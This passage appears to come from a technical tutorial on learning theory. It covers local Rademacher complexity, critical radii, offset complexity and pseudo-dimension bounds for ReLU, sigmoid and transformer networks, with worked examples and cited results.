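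The constants are large. For squared loss with M = 1, the Bernstein constant B is 36, so 49B + 14 is 1,778. Stating the radius in terms of predictions instead of losses also makes the constant on the radius larger. A contraction inequality due to Michel Ledoux and Talagrand bounds the Rademacher complexity of the losses by the loss's Lipschitz constant times the complexity of the predictions. Bartlett and colleagues use it to bound the excess risk by 705r*/B plus a multiple of γ/n, where r* comes from the local complexity of the predictions. They note that the 705 would be 7 if the excess losses formed a star-shaped class.

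### Comparing sample and population norms

For squared loss, the basic inequality also gave E_n[(f̂ − f*)²] ≤ 2E_n[ξ(f̂ − f*)], which bounds the error at the sampled inputs. To extend this bound to new inputs, we need the average of h² over the sample to be close to its expectation, and the critical radius also determines when this holds.

The reason is that the same concentration inequality applies to the squares. If h takes values between −1 and 1, the variance of h² is at most E[h⁴] ≤ E[h²], so it is at most δ² for functions within δ. Squaring at most doubles the Rademacher complexity, because the slope of h² is at most 2 on that interval. Bartlett and colleagues obtain two statements for a star-shaped class, each with probability at least 1 − e^(−γ):

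- If δ² ≥ 10R(δ) + 11γ/n, every h with E[h²] ≤ δ² has E_n[h²] ≤ 2δ².
- If δ² ≥ 20R(δ) + 26γ/n, every h with E_n[h²] ≤ δ² has E[h²] ≤ 2δ².

Since R(δ) ≤ δδ_n beyond the critical radius, both conditions hold once δ exceeds a large enough multiple of both δ_n and √(γ/n). Rescaling then shows that the two norms of any function well outside that radius agree to within a factor of √2.

At smaller radii, the population and sample norms can disagree completely. A function equal to 1 on a region of probability 1/n and 0 elsewhere has population norm 1/√n, but for large n about 37% of samples contain no observation in the region, and the function's sample norm is then zero. In a rich class, every sample has some function for which this happens. For example, with more features than observations, some nonzero linear function is zero at all n inputs.

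### Three fixed points

The calculations below use prediction differences and set unspecified constants to one.

**A linear class with p parameters.** Let h(x) = w·φ(x), where the p features φ are uncorrelated with mean square 1, so that ‖h‖ is the length of the vector w. For given signs, the best w of length δ points in the direction of the vector (1/n)Σσᵢφ(Xᵢ), and the supremum is δ times the length of that vector. The expected squared length is p/n, because the cross terms between observations average to zero. The expected length is at most the square root of this, so

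R(δ) ≤ δ√(p/n).

Setting δ√(p/n) = δ² gives δ_n = √(p/n) and δ_n² = p/n. With p = 100 parameters and n = 10,000 observations, δ_n² is 0.01. The global complexity of the functions with norm at most 1 is √(p/n) = 0.1, ten times as large.

**A class of pseudo-dimension V.** Van der Laan lists the local complexity of such a class as δ√(V log(1/δ)/n), which follows from a bound on its covering numbers. The equation to solve is

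δ² = (V/n) log(1/δ).

The unknown is now inside a logarithm too, but a rough value is enough there. Since δ² is at least V/n once log(1/δ) ≥ 1, log(1/δ) is at most ½ log(n/V). Substituting this gives

δ_n² ≤ (V/(2n)) log(n/V).

For V = 100 and n = 10,000, this upper bound is 0.023, and solving the equation numerically gives 0.020. A linear class with 100 parameters has about the same pseudo-dimension, so in this example the more general method gives a result twice as large as the method specific to linear classes. The general method also applies to classes with no linear structure, including neural networks.

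**A smoothness class with β > d/2.** Write each function as a series h = Σθⱼφⱼ in uncorrelated functions φⱼ of mean square 1 that oscillate faster as j increases. Smoothness limits the coefficients through Σθⱼ²/λⱼ ≤ 1, where λⱼ is of order j^(−2β/d), so smoother functions have less weight on fast oscillations. Bartlett and colleagues quote a bound of Shahar Mendelson's for classes of this form:

R(δ) ≤ √((2/n) Σ min(δ², λⱼ)).

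About δ^(−d/β) of the λⱼ exceed δ². Each of these contributes δ² to the sum, for a total of δ^(2−d/β). The remaining λⱼ add up to the same order, provided that β > d/2; otherwise their sum is infinite. Up to constants,

R(δ) = δ^(1−d/(2β))/√n.

Setting this equal to δ² gives δ^(1+d/(2β)) = n^(−1/2), and therefore

δ_n² = n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

This is Stone's rate. The calculation needs no separate balancing of approximation and statistical error, because here least squares searches the whole smoothness class.

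| Class, with n = 10,000 | δ_n² | Global complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, p = 100 | 0.010 | 0.1 |
| Pseudo-dimension V = 100 | 0.020 | 0.1 |
| Smoothness β = 10, d = 10 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

At β = d/2 the advantage disappears, since both columns are then of order n^(−1/2). For rougher targets, the upper bound of Liang and colleagues for a smoothness class is of order n^(−β/d), slower than Stone's rate. With d = 10 and β = 2, the exponents are −1/5 and −2/7. Network analyses avoid this problem because the estimator is chosen from a class of finite pseudo-dimension that only approximates the smooth functions. The second fixed point then applies at any smoothness, and β enters through the approximation error.

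### Estimating the radius from the sample

R(δ) depends on the distribution of the inputs, which is unknown. The fixed points above get around this with general bounds on the class, which may be pessimistic for a particular distribution. Bartlett and colleagues instead compute a radius from the data. They average over the random signs while holding the observed inputs fixed, measure distance by the sample norm, and center the ball at the fitted function f̂ instead of the unknown target. Their estimated function is

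ψ̂(r) = c₁ E_σ sup { (1/n) Σ σᵢf(Xᵢ) : E_n[(f − f̂)²] ≤ c₃r } + c₂γ/n,

where E_σ averages over the signs only. With probability at least 1 − 4e^(−γ), the fixed point r̂* of ψ̂ can replace r* in their error bound. For a simplified version of the estimate, they also prove that the data-based fixed point exceeds the true one by no more than a constant factor.

The norm comparison justifies these replacements. The fitted function f̂ is close to the target in both norms, so a somewhat larger ball around f̂ in the empirical norm contains the ball around the target.

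The constants make the bound a poor guide to the actual error. For squared loss with prediction errors between −1 and 1, c₁ is 80, c₂ is 124 and c₃ is about 2,826. Because r̂* is at least 124γ/n and the bound multiplies it by 705, the bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible loss in this setting, unless n is above 87,000γ. The authors say they have no reason to think the constants are optimal.

Computation is straightforward for kernel regression, where the eigenvalues of an n-by-n matrix bound the local complexity. It is harder for networks because each draw of signs requires maximizing a nonconvex function of the weights. If the optimizer stops short of the maximum, the estimated complexity is too small and the guarantee is invalid. Network classes are also nonconvex, but the theorem assumes convexity so that ψ̂ is sub-root wherever f̂ lies.

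### Offset Rademacher complexity

Liang and colleagues do without a radius. In place of the condition ‖h‖ ≤ δ, they subtract a quadratic penalty from the Rademacher average:

E sup { (1/n) Σ [σᵢh(Xᵢ) − c·h(Xᵢ)²] : h in G }.

A function with large values may correlate well with the signs, but scaling it up increases the correlation linearly and the penalty quadratically. The supremum therefore comes from functions of moderate size, even without an explicit restriction on size.

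The linear class shows how much this simplifies the calculation. Write h(x) = w·x, let s = Σσᵢxᵢ, and let A be the matrix Σxᵢxᵢᵀ, which we assume to be invertible. Maximizing w·s − c·wᵀAw over all w gives sᵀA⁻¹s/(4c). The expectation of sᵀA⁻¹s over the signs is exactly p, so the offset complexity is

p/(4cn).

This again gives the rate p/n, but it takes only a single maximization, with no assumption about how the inputs correlate and no equation to solve. For a finite class of N functions, the offset complexity is at most log N/(2cn). With N = 1,000, n = 10,000 and c = 1, this bound is 0.00035. The usual bound on the global complexity, √(2 log N/n) for functions with values in [−1, 1], is 0.037.

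If the class is convex, the average loss of f̂ is lower than that of any other function f in the class by at least E_n[(f̂ − f)²]. The basic inequality discards this term, and keeping it produces the negative quadratic penalty. The asymmetric decomposition of Jiao and colleagues is similar but keeps a negative multiple of the expected excess loss.

For a class that is not convex, Liang and colleagues switch to the Star estimator, a two-step procedure that Jean-Yves Audibert introduced for finite classes. It first finds the least-squares fit ĝ and then runs least squares again over all weighted averages of ĝ and one other member of the class. For networks, this means training a second network together with a mixing weight. The resulting fit satisfies the inequality above with a factor of 1/18 on the quadratic term. In the earlier example of a class containing only the constants +1 and −1,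 the second step can choose any constant in between, so it picks the sample mean and avoids the slow rate.

Ordinary least squares also yields an offset bound without convexity if the class contains the target. Write h = f̂ − f*. The basic inequality gives E_n[h²] ≤ 2E_n[ξh]. Doubling it and subtracting E_n[h²] from both sides gives

E_n[h²] ≤ 4E_n[ξh] − E_n[h²].

This controls the error only at the sampled inputs, so the norm comparison is still necessary for new ones.

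The critical radius can be used to bound the offset process. At distance s ≥ δ_n from the target, the noise is at most about sδ_n and the penalty is about cs². The noise minus the penalty is therefore at most about δ_n²/(4c), so distant functions contribute at most order δ_n². Liang and colleagues make this rigorous for star-shaped classes, proving that the offset process attains its supremum within a critical radius and that the supremum is at most the square of that radius.

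| | Critical radius | Radius estimated from data | Offset complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Lipschitz, with the Bernstein condition | Lipschitz, with quadratic growth | Squared |
| Class | Any, when the reference is the target | Convex | Convex, or any class with the Star estimator |
| Outcomes and predictions | Bounded | Bounded | May be unbounded |
| Calculation | A bound on R(δ) and its fixed point | Suprema over balls around f̂ | One penalized supremum |

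The high-probability theorem allows unbounded outcomes, and therefore Gaussian noise, but it replaces boundedness with other conditions. The noise and the functions need controlled fourth moments. For every difference h simultaneously, the sample average of h² must also be at least 1 − c/4 times its expectation. For the Star estimator c/4 is 1/72, so no sample average may fall more than about 1.4% below its expectation. A class that contains functions supported on very small regions violates this condition, because some of them are zero at every sampled input. Liang and colleagues note that the condition can sometimes be limited to functions outside a critical radius, but this adds the square of that radius to the bound.

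Farrell and colleagues use the critical radius for deep networks. Their argument covers both logistic and squared loss and applies to a network fitted in a single step. Tengyuan Liang co-wrote both papers.

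## Computing the pseudo-dimension of a network

A class of pseudo-dimension V has a squared critical radius of at most about (V/(2n)) log(n/V). To use this for a neural network we need V, which depends on the number of parameters W, the depth L and the activation function. For ReLU networks V is at most of order WL log W, and some ReLU networks come close to this bound.

### Shattering, and straight lines worked by hand

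A class of functions that output only 0 or 1 shatters a set of m points if its members produce all 2^m possible labelings of the set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For a class of real-valued functions, we label each point 1 where the function is positive and 0 elsewhere, and take the VC dimension of the resulting 0–1 functions.

Pseudo-dimension allows a different threshold at each point. A class pseudo-shatters the points x₁, …, x_m if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_m such that, for each of the 2^m patterns of "above" and "not above", some function f in the class has f(xᵢ) > rᵢ at exactly the points marked "above". The same thresholds must work for every pattern. The pseudo-dimension V is the largest m for which the class pseudo-shatters some set of m points. Setting every threshold to zero gives the VC dimension, which is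 therefore never larger than V.

Take the straight lines f(x) = ax + b on the real line. Given two points and any two thresholds, we can draw a line that passes one unit above or below each threshold as we choose, so V is at least 2. Now take three points x₁ < x₂ < x₃. The middle one is a weighted average of the others, x₂ = tx₁ + (1 − t)x₃, and every line satisfies

f(x₂) = t f(x₁) + (1 − t) f(x₃).

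Let s = tr₁ + (1 − t)r₃, the height at x₂ of the line joining the two outer thresholds. If r₂ ≥ s, no line can be above only the middle threshold, because a line at or below both outer thresholds has f(x₂) ≤ s ≤ r₂. If r₂ < s, no line can be above only the two outer thresholds, because it would have f(x₂) > s > r₂. A pattern is missing in both cases, so V = 2.

Here V equals the number of parameters, and the same holds for weighted sums of p linearly independent features. In general, V can be larger or smaller than the number of parameters. The functions sin(ax) have one parameter and infinite pseudo-dimension. Anthony and Bartlett (2009), in *Neural Network Learning*, point out that a network of linear units computes a linear function no matter how many parameters it has. With ten inputs and no activation function, a network with 21,401 parameters has V = 11.

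### Why the two dimensions differ for networks

Most results about networks concern the VC dimension, but the error bound for regression needs the pseudo-dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) states that the two are equal for any network with a fixed architecture and fixed activation functions. It cites a theorem of Anthony and Bartlett, but that theorem only bounds the pseudo-dimension of a network by the VC dimension of a larger one.

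The larger network has an extra input y and an extra output unit, which compares the original output f(x) with y. With suitable weights, this unit outputs 1 exactly when f(x) > y. So if the original network pseudo-shatters points x_i with thresholds r_i, the larger network shatters the points (x_i, r_i). The construction adds one unit and two parameters. If the original output unit is linear, as in regression, y can feed directly into it and no new unit is needed. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) uses this version, with d + 1 inputs and W + 1 weights.

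Equality fails even for a network with one input and one hidden ReLU unit, which computes c·max(ax + b, 0) + e. Such a function never changes direction, so the set where it is positive is a half-line, the whole line or empty. These sets can shatter two points but not three, because none of them contains the two outer points without the middle one. The VC dimension is 2. But the class pseudo-shatters the points 0, 1 and 2 with thresholds 0, 1 and 2:

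| Points where f exceeds its threshold | A function that does this |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 − 2 max(1 − x, 0) |
| 2 | 3 max(x − 1, 0) |
| 0 and 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.5 + 3 max(x − 1, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | 3 max(x, 0) |
| All three | 3 |

The pseudo-dimension is therefore at least 3. The mistake does not affect the bounds that follow, because lower bounds on the VC dimension are also lower bounds on V, and the proof of the upper bound works for arbitrary thresholds with almost no change.

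Bounding the network's output does not raise V either. Anthony and Bartlett prove that applying a non-decreasing function, such as clipping, to every member of a class cannot increase its pseudo-dimension. Farrell and colleagues instead remove networks whose output exceeds the bound, which also cannot raise V.

### The upper bound: counting regions of parameter space

If a network with W parameters pseudo-shatters m inputs with m corresponding thresholds, then varying the parameters while holding the inputs and thresholds fixed must produce all 2^m patterns of outputs above and below the thresholds. The proof by Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues bounds the number of patterns that can occur and finds the m at which this bound falls below 2^m.

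For a fixed input, a ReLU network's output is a piecewise polynomial in its parameters, with one polynomial for each set of active units. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units, w₃ max(w₁x, 0) + w₄ max(w₂x, 0), and set x = 1. The signs of w₁ and w₂ split parameter space into four regions. The output is w₁w₃ + w₂w₄ where both are positive, w₁w₃ where only w₁ is positive, w₂w₄ where only w₂ is positive, and zero where neither is.

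The other ingredient is a lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren. Suppose we have N polynomials of degree at most D in v variables, with v ≤ N, and record for each whether it is positive. As the variables range over all real values, the number of different sign patterns is at most

2(2eND/v)^v.

With one variable, the number of patterns is small because the polynomials have at most ND roots in total, so the pattern can change at no more than ND places, whereas 2^N patterns are conceivable.

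The proof applies the lemma once per layer. Let kᵢ be the number of units in layer i, and Wᵢ the total number of parameters in layers 1 to i. The output layer is layer L + 1.

1. In the first layer, the sum entering each unit is linear in the parameters. There are k₁ units and m inputs, hence mk₁ linear functions, and the lemma limits their sign patterns to 2(2emk₁/W₁)^W₁. Parameter space splits into at most that many regions. Within each region, we know which first-layer units are active for which inputs.
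2. Inside one of these regions, the sum entering a second-layer unit multiplies new weights by linear functions, so it is a polynomial of degree 2. Its variables are the W₂ parameters of the first two layers. The lemma splits the region again, into at most 2(2em·2k₂/W₂)^W₂ parts.
3. Each further layer raises the degree by one and splits every existing region in the same way.
4. After the last hidden layer, the network's output at each of the m inputs is a polynomial of degree L + 1 in all W parameters. Subtracting a threshold changes neither its degree nor its variables, so the lemma limits the number of above/not-above patterns in each region.

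The published proof sets every threshold to zero, and step 4 is the only place where this matters. Multiplying the counts gives

number of patterns ≤ ∏ 2(2em·i·kᵢ/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ,

where the product runs over i = 1, …, L + 1. Pseudo-shattering requires 2^m to be no larger than this. Taking logarithms to base 2,

m ≤ L + 1 + Σ Wᵢ log₂(2em·i·kᵢ/Wᵢ).

The left side is linear in m and the right side only logarithmic, so the inequality fails once m is large enough. Solving it approximately, with S = ΣWᵢ and R = Σ i·kᵢ, yields

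V ≤ L + 1 + S log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)).

Since S is at most (L + 1)W and log R is of order log W, the bound is of order WL log W. It holds for weights of any size and for any feedforward architecture, including those with connections that skip layers.

Goldberg and Jerrum earlier found a bound of order W². Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues also prove a bound of order WU, where U is the number of units. For ReLU networks, the WU bound improves on WL log W only when the layers have fewer than about log W units.

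### Effective depth

The sum S counts each parameter once for its own layer and once for every layer after it. It therefore counts a first-layer weight L + 1 times and an output weight once. The ratio S/W, which Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues call the effective depth, is the average number of times S counts a parameter. It lies between 1 and L + 1, and the bound is of order W log U times the effective depth.

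Changing an early weight alters the sums entering every later unit, so it can switch units on or off throughout the network, while changing an output weight switches none. The following networks all have ten inputs and three hidden layers, and the first two have the same number of parameters.

| Units in the three hidden layers | W | Effective depth | Bound on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 10, 10 | 1,181 | 3.35 | 53,000 |
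| 10, 10, 80 | 1,181 | 2.21 | 39,000 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 21,401 | 2.57 | 893,000 |

Moving the wide layer from the front to the back lowers the bound by about a quarter. The table gives only upper bounds, so the true dimensions may not differ. But the networks that come closest to the upper bound have most of their parameters near the input. A wide perceptron of constant width has an effective depth of about (L + 2)/2, which is roughly half the number of layers when the network is deep.

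### The 21,401-parameter network in full

Take the earlier network with d = 10 inputs and L = 3 hidden layers of H = 100 units. Its running totals Wᵢ are 1,100, 11,200, 21,300 and 21,401, so S = 55,001. The weighted count of units is R = 100 + 2 × 100 + 3 × 100 + 4 × 1 = 604. Then 2eR is about 3,284, whose base-2 logarithm is 11.7, and the bound becomes

V ≤ 4 + 55,001 × log₂(6,567 × 11.7) ≈ 893,000.

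Solving the inequality for m numerically avoids the approximation in the last step. At m = 1,000,000, the number of patterns is at most 2^766,000, which is too few for shattering. At m = 700,000, the bound is 2^737,000, which does not rule out shattering. The two sides are equal at about m = 742,000.

People often skip this calculation and use WL log W itself as the value of V. With natural logarithms, ln 21,401 is 9.97 and

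WL ln W = 21,401 × 3 × 9.97 ≈ 640,000.

This is a convenient figure for the size of V, but it is not a proven bound, because the short form of the theorem omits a constant factor. The figure also depends on the base of the logarithm and on which layers L counts. Base-2 logarithms give 924,000. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues include the output layer in L, as do Achour and colleagues, which makes L = 4 and the natural-log figure 854,000. Farrell and colleagues count only hidden layers.

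All of these values are 30 to 43 times the number of parameters. The error bound requires the number of observations to exceed the pseudo-dimension, so a proof that uses any of these values needs more than half a million observations for this network. The network's true V may be well below 742,000, because the matching lower bound is for specially designed networks.

### The lower bound: storing labels in the digits of a weight

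To show that the upper bound is nearly tight, we need a network that shatters about WL log W points. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues construct one using bit extraction, where a single weight stores many labels.

Suppose the points form a table with q rows and m columns, and we want to give each cell an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. The network's input has two blocks. The first has q entries, with a 1 in the position of the cell's row and 0 elsewhere, and the second has m entries that mark the column in the same way. We encode each row's m labels as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. For example, the labels 1, 0, 1 become 0.101 in binary, which is 0.625. These q numbers are the weights on the first block, so a single unit outputs the number for the marked row.

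The remaining layers read off the digits. The first digit is 1 if the number is at least ½. Doubling the number and subtracting that digit moves the next digit into first place. Starting from 0.625, the first digit is 1 and the remainder is 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25. This is below ½, so the second digit is 0 and the remainder is 0.5. The third digit is 1. ReLU units can test exactly whether a is at least ½, even though they are continuous, because the number has only m digits and so cannot lie strictly between ½ − 2^(−m) and ½. The difference

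max(1 + 2^m(a − ½), 0) − max(2^m(a − ½), 0)

equals 1 when a ≥ ½ and 0 when a ≤ ½ − 2^(−m). At the end, one unit per column adds the digit to the corresponding entry of the second block and subtracts 1. Only the marked column can give a positive result, so the sum of these units is the desired label.

Changing the labels changes only the q weights. Each digit takes a constant number of layers, so m can be proportional to L, and q can be proportional to W. The network therefore shatters on the order of WL points, as Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir showed in 1998.

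The newer construction gains the logarithmic factor by reading r binary digits at a time. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and uses small subnetworks in parallel to find the part that contains the number. This takes five layers for any r, but the number of parameters grows like r·2^r. The construction's formulas give the following sizes for a table with 1,000 rows and 10 columns.

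| Digits read at a time | Layers, with output | Parameters | Points shattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 1,322 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 28 | 1,332 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 13 | 2,090 | 10,000 |

Reading two digits at a time nearly halves the depth and adds ten parameters. The best r is about half of log₂(W/L), which makes the number of shattered points of order WL log(W/L). Formally, there is a constant C such that, whenever W > CL > C², some ReLU network with at most W parameters and L layers has VC dimension at least WL log(W/L)/C.

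The two bounds are of the same order unless L is nearly as large as W. Bit extraction cannot improve the lower bound, because reading the last bit of an m-bit number means deciding whether an integer below 2^m is odd or even. The answer changes 2^m − 1 times as the integer runs from 0 to 2^m − 1, so a piecewise linear function needs a comparable number of pieces to compute it. A network with L layers and W parameters produces at most (CW/L)^L pieces for some constant C, so m is at most of order L log(W/L).

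These networks need slopes of order 2^m and weights precise to m binary digits. Nothing suggests that training on ordinary data would find them. But Farrell and colleagues allow weights of any size, so their class may contain such networks, and a bound that uses only W, L and the activation function must cover them.

### Other activation functions

The counting argument also explains how the dimension depends on the activation function. Each lower bound in the table holds for some network of the given size, not for every network.

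| Activation | Example | Upper bound, order | Lower bound, order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | Step function | W log W | W log W |
| Piecewise linear | ReLU | WL log W, or WU | WL log(W/L) |
| Piecewise polynomial | Squared ReLU | WL² + WL log W, or WU | WL log(W/L) |
| Sigmoid or tanh | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | W²U² | W² |

With a step function, a layer's outputs are constants once we know which units are on, so the sums entering the next layer depend only on that next layer's weights. Each parameter therefore counts once, the effective depth is 1, and the bound does not depend on the network's depth.

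If each unit squares a polynomial, the degree roughly doubles with every layer and reaches about 2^L. The lemma's bound contains the degree raised to the power of the number of parameters, so taking logarithms adds a term of order L for each parameter and each layer. Summing these terms over W parameters and L layers gives WL².

A sigmoid is not piecewise polynomial, so the proof needs a different tool. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, set out the two theorems it uses. Karpinski and Macintyre showed that the VC dimension is at most of the order of log B plus a term roughly proportional to the number of parameters W, where B is the largest number of connected components in the solution set of certain systems of equations. Khovanskii bounded log B by a quantity of order q², plus smaller terms, when the equations contain q exponentials.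 For a sigmoid network with U units, the system can have W equations, each with one exponential per unit, so q is WU and the bound is of order W²U².

Anthony and Bartlett give an explicit version for networks in which every unit, including the output, is a sigmoid. Counting the output among the U units, it is

V ≤ ((W + 2)U)² + 11(W + 2)U log₂(18(W + 2)U²).

For a sigmoid network with the shape of the 21,401-parameter example, the W²U² bound is about 4 × 10¹³, compared with 893,000 for ReLU. The bound for tanh is of the same order, because tanh(z) = 2 sigmoid(2z) − 1, and the weights and biases can absorb the difference. The large sigmoid figure may be due more to the proof than to the networks, since the lower bound is only W². But anyone who derives a rate for sigmoid networks this way has to use the upper bound.

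### Derivatives of networks

Some applications fit a network's derivatives as well as its values, for example when solving differential equations. The error bound then needs the pseudo-dimension of the derivatives. Yang, Yang and Xiang (2023), in *Nearly Optimal VC-Dimension and Pseudo-Dimension Bounds for Deep Neural Network Derivatives*, consider all first partial derivatives of ReLU networks with d inputs, at most L hidden layers and at most H units per layer. They prove that both the VC dimension and the pseudo-dimension of this class are at most

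C H²L² log₂ L log₂ H,

where C does not depend on H or L. The theorem allows every positive H and L, but it can hold only when both are at least 2, since the right side is otherwise zero.

Since W is of order H²L for a deep perceptron, the bound is of order WL log L log H, which is within a logarithmic factor of the bound for the networks themselves. The region argument makes this plausible. Within a region where the active units are fixed, the derivative at a given input is a sum of products of weights, one for each path through active units, so it is a polynomial of degree at most L + 1, like the output. Earlier work treated the factors in the chain rule as unrelated, and the resulting error bound grew like L^(5/2) instead of L.

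### Transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes a sequence of T vectors and alternates feedforward layers with attention layers. For each position, an attention layer computes a score for every position it can attend to and takes a weighted average of their contents. In softmax attention, the usual kind, the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Hard attention puts all the weight on the position with the highest score, or splits it equally among positions that tie.

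Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, study hard attention with ReLU feedforward layers. Here L is the number of blocks, each an attention layer followed by a short feedforward network. For every such architecture with W parameters that outputs a yes-or-no answer, they prove that

VC dimension ≤ C·WL log(TW).

They also show that for T ≥ 3 and W at least a constant times L, some architecture within the same limits has VC dimension at least c·WL(log T + log(W/L)). Both results assume exact real arithmetic, fixed positional encodings (the vectors that mark each position in the sequence) and no layer normalization.

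The upper bound again comes from counting regions. Hard attention depends only on which scores are larger, and the difference between two scores is a polynomial in the parameters once the earlier choices are fixed. Comparing all pairs of positions for each query adds a number of polynomials proportional to T³, and taking the logarithm turns this into a multiple of log T. The bound therefore grows slowly with input length. With a billion parameters, going from a thousand positions to a million raises log(TW) by a quarter. The theorem covers binary outputs, but the same count should also bound the pseudo-dimension, because subtracting a threshold from a real-valued output again leaves the degree unchanged.

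Softmax attention also involves exponentials, so its bound relies on the weaker method used for sigmoids. Dooley and colleagues prove that a softmax transformer with a fixed number of layers and parameters has VC dimension at most of order T⁴. There is one exponential for each pair of positions, so q is of order T², and the bound from Khovanskii's theorem grows with q². They do not specify how the constant depends on the transformer, so the result shows how the dimension grows with the input length but not with W or L. Their lower bound, of order T, uses a transformer whose positional encoding changes with the function it has to compute.

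Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, work directly with the pseudo-dimension and use model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, to show that it is finite for softmax transformers whose feedforward layers use ReLU or the smooth alternatives GELU or SiLU. Finiteness is enough to prove that a sufficiently large transformer trained on sufficiently many examples comes as close as desired to the best possible predictor. A convergence rate in terms of network size would also require an explicit bound on V.

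## From pseudo-dimension to a high-probability error bound

A finite pseudo-dimension limits the covering number of a network class, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every network in the class on the sample to a given accuracy. The covering numbers in turn limit the class's local Rademacher complexity.

### Covering numbers

With the n sampled inputs fixed, the distance between two functions is their largest difference at any of these inputs. An ε-cover of a class is a list of functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of some function on the list. The covering number N(ε) is the length of the shortest such list. For example, ten constants are enough to cover all constants between −1 and 1 at ε = 0.1.

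Anthony and Bartlett's book gives the bound that links covering numbers to pseudo-dimension. If all functions in the class lie between −M and M, the pseudo-dimension is V, and n ≥ V, then

N(ε) ≤ (2eMn/(εV))^V.

The bound follows from a counting argument. At each of the n sampled inputs, mark thresholds at spacing ε between −M and M, giving at most 2Mn/ε input-threshold pairs. For each function, record which thresholds it exceeds at each input. Two functions with the same record differ by at most ε at every sampled input, so picking one function for each record gives an ε-cover. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension V produces at most (em/V)^V labelings of m points when m ≥ V. Here the points are the pairs, the labelings are the records, and the VC dimension is V by the definition of pseudo-dimension. Setting m = 2Mn/ε gives the bound.

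The later calculations use only log N(ε), which grows slowly as ε shrinks. With V = 100, n = 10,000 and M = 1, the bound on log N(ε) is about 860 at ε = 0.1 and 1,090 at ε = 0.01.

### Dudley's integral

For a finite list of N functions whose sample norms are at most s, Massart's lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity by

s√(2 log N/n).

The factor s is what makes localization possible, since smaller functions have proportionally smaller averages against the signs.

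To apply the lemma to infinitely many functions, we take all differences f − f* with sample norm at most s and replace each with the nearest member of a cover at some scale α. Subtracting f* from every function doesn't change the distances between them, so the same covering bound applies. The replacement changes any sign-weighted average by at most α, so the complexity is roughly s√(2 log N(α)/n) + α.

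Dudley's integral refines this by using many covers at once. It approximates each function first by zero, then by a member of a coarse cover, then by members of covers at half the scale, a quarter, and so on. At scale u, consecutive approximations differ by at most about 3u, so Massart's lemma bounds the contribution of that scale by a multiple of u√(log N(u)/n). Adding up the scales, and stopping at α, gives

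complexity ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(log N(u)) du,

where the integral runs from α to s. It starts at s because every function in the ball is already within s of zero. The term 4α accounts for the detail finer than α.

Now insert the Anthony–Bartlett bound and choose α = s√(V/n). The integrand is largest at the lower limit and the interval is shorter than s, so the integral is at most

s√(V log(2eMn/(αV))).

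The logarithm equals log(2eM/s) + (3/2) log(n/V). If s ≥ 1/n and n ≥ (2eM)², this is at most 3 log n, and the whole expression is at most

25s√(V log n/n).

If a population radius of δ corresponds to a sample radius of at most 2δ, the local complexity is therefore of order δ√(V log n/n). Setting this equal to δ² gives a squared critical radius of order

δ_n² ≈ V log n/n.

Taking the star hull does not change this order. The earlier figure of (V/(2n)) log(n/V) has a slightly smaller logarithm because here we round log(n/V) up to log n.

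For a class of finite pseudo-dimension, a single cover at scale s√(V/n) would give the same order as Dudley's integral, because log N(u) barely changes with u. The integral gives a better bound for richer classes. For functions of smoothness β, log N(u) grows like u^(−d/β), and the integral is of order s^(1−d/(2β)) when β > d/2. The earlier calculation for smoothness classes used this local complexity to obtain Stone's rate.

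### Why a global dimension gives a local bound

V is the pseudo-dimension of the whole network class, including networks far from the target. The networks near the target may well have the same pseudo-dimension, since a function can go above and below its thresholds by tiny amounts. The radius s enters the calculation separately, through the upper limit of the integral. Halving s halves the range of scales and so roughly halves the complexity, without changing V.

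Jiao and colleagues caution that bounding the pseudo-dimension does not by itself guarantee that local complexity decreases with the radius. They are right, because the calculation above needs the functions to be small on the sample. In practice, we define "near the target" by the population norm or excess risk, and a function can be near in either sense without being small on the sample.

A narrow spike is an example of this for the population norm. Three ReLU units can produce a spike of height 1 and any width, so its population norm can be arbitrarily close to zero. If we center the spike on one sampled input whose random sign is +1, its average against the signs is 1/n. The local complexity of a class containing all such spikes is therefore at least about 1/n at every radius. This does not worsen the rate, because 1/n is less than δ² for every δ above n^(−1/2), and the critical radius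 is at least of that order here.

Localizing by excess risk can fail more seriously if we measure excess risk from the best network in the class. In the earlier |x| example, the two mirror-image networks both have zero excess risk, so they remain in the localized class at every radius. Because they are a fixed distance apart, the local complexity stays of order n^(−1/2), even though the pseudo-dimension is finite. Measuring excess risk from f* removes the problem, as it did for the Bernstein condition.

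The fast-rate proof that Jiao and colleagues give shows how the variance condition completes the argument. They consider all networks with excess risk at most r and let A be the local complexity of their excess losses. By the Bernstein condition, the mean square of each excess loss is at most Br in the population. On the sample it can be larger, but symmetrization and contraction bound the increase by a multiple of A. Massart's lemma with a single cover of size N then gives, ignoring constants and the discretization error,

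A ≤ √((Br + A) log N/n).

Solving for A gives a bound of order √(Br log N/n) + log N/n. Only the first term shrinks with r. The second term covers cases like the spike, and it is of the same order as the squared critical radius, so including it does not worsen the order of the final bound.

### The proof for deep networks

Farrell and colleagues handle the same difficulty by comparing the two norms explicitly. They then improve a known radius once, bound the critical radius, and repeat the improvement until they reach it.

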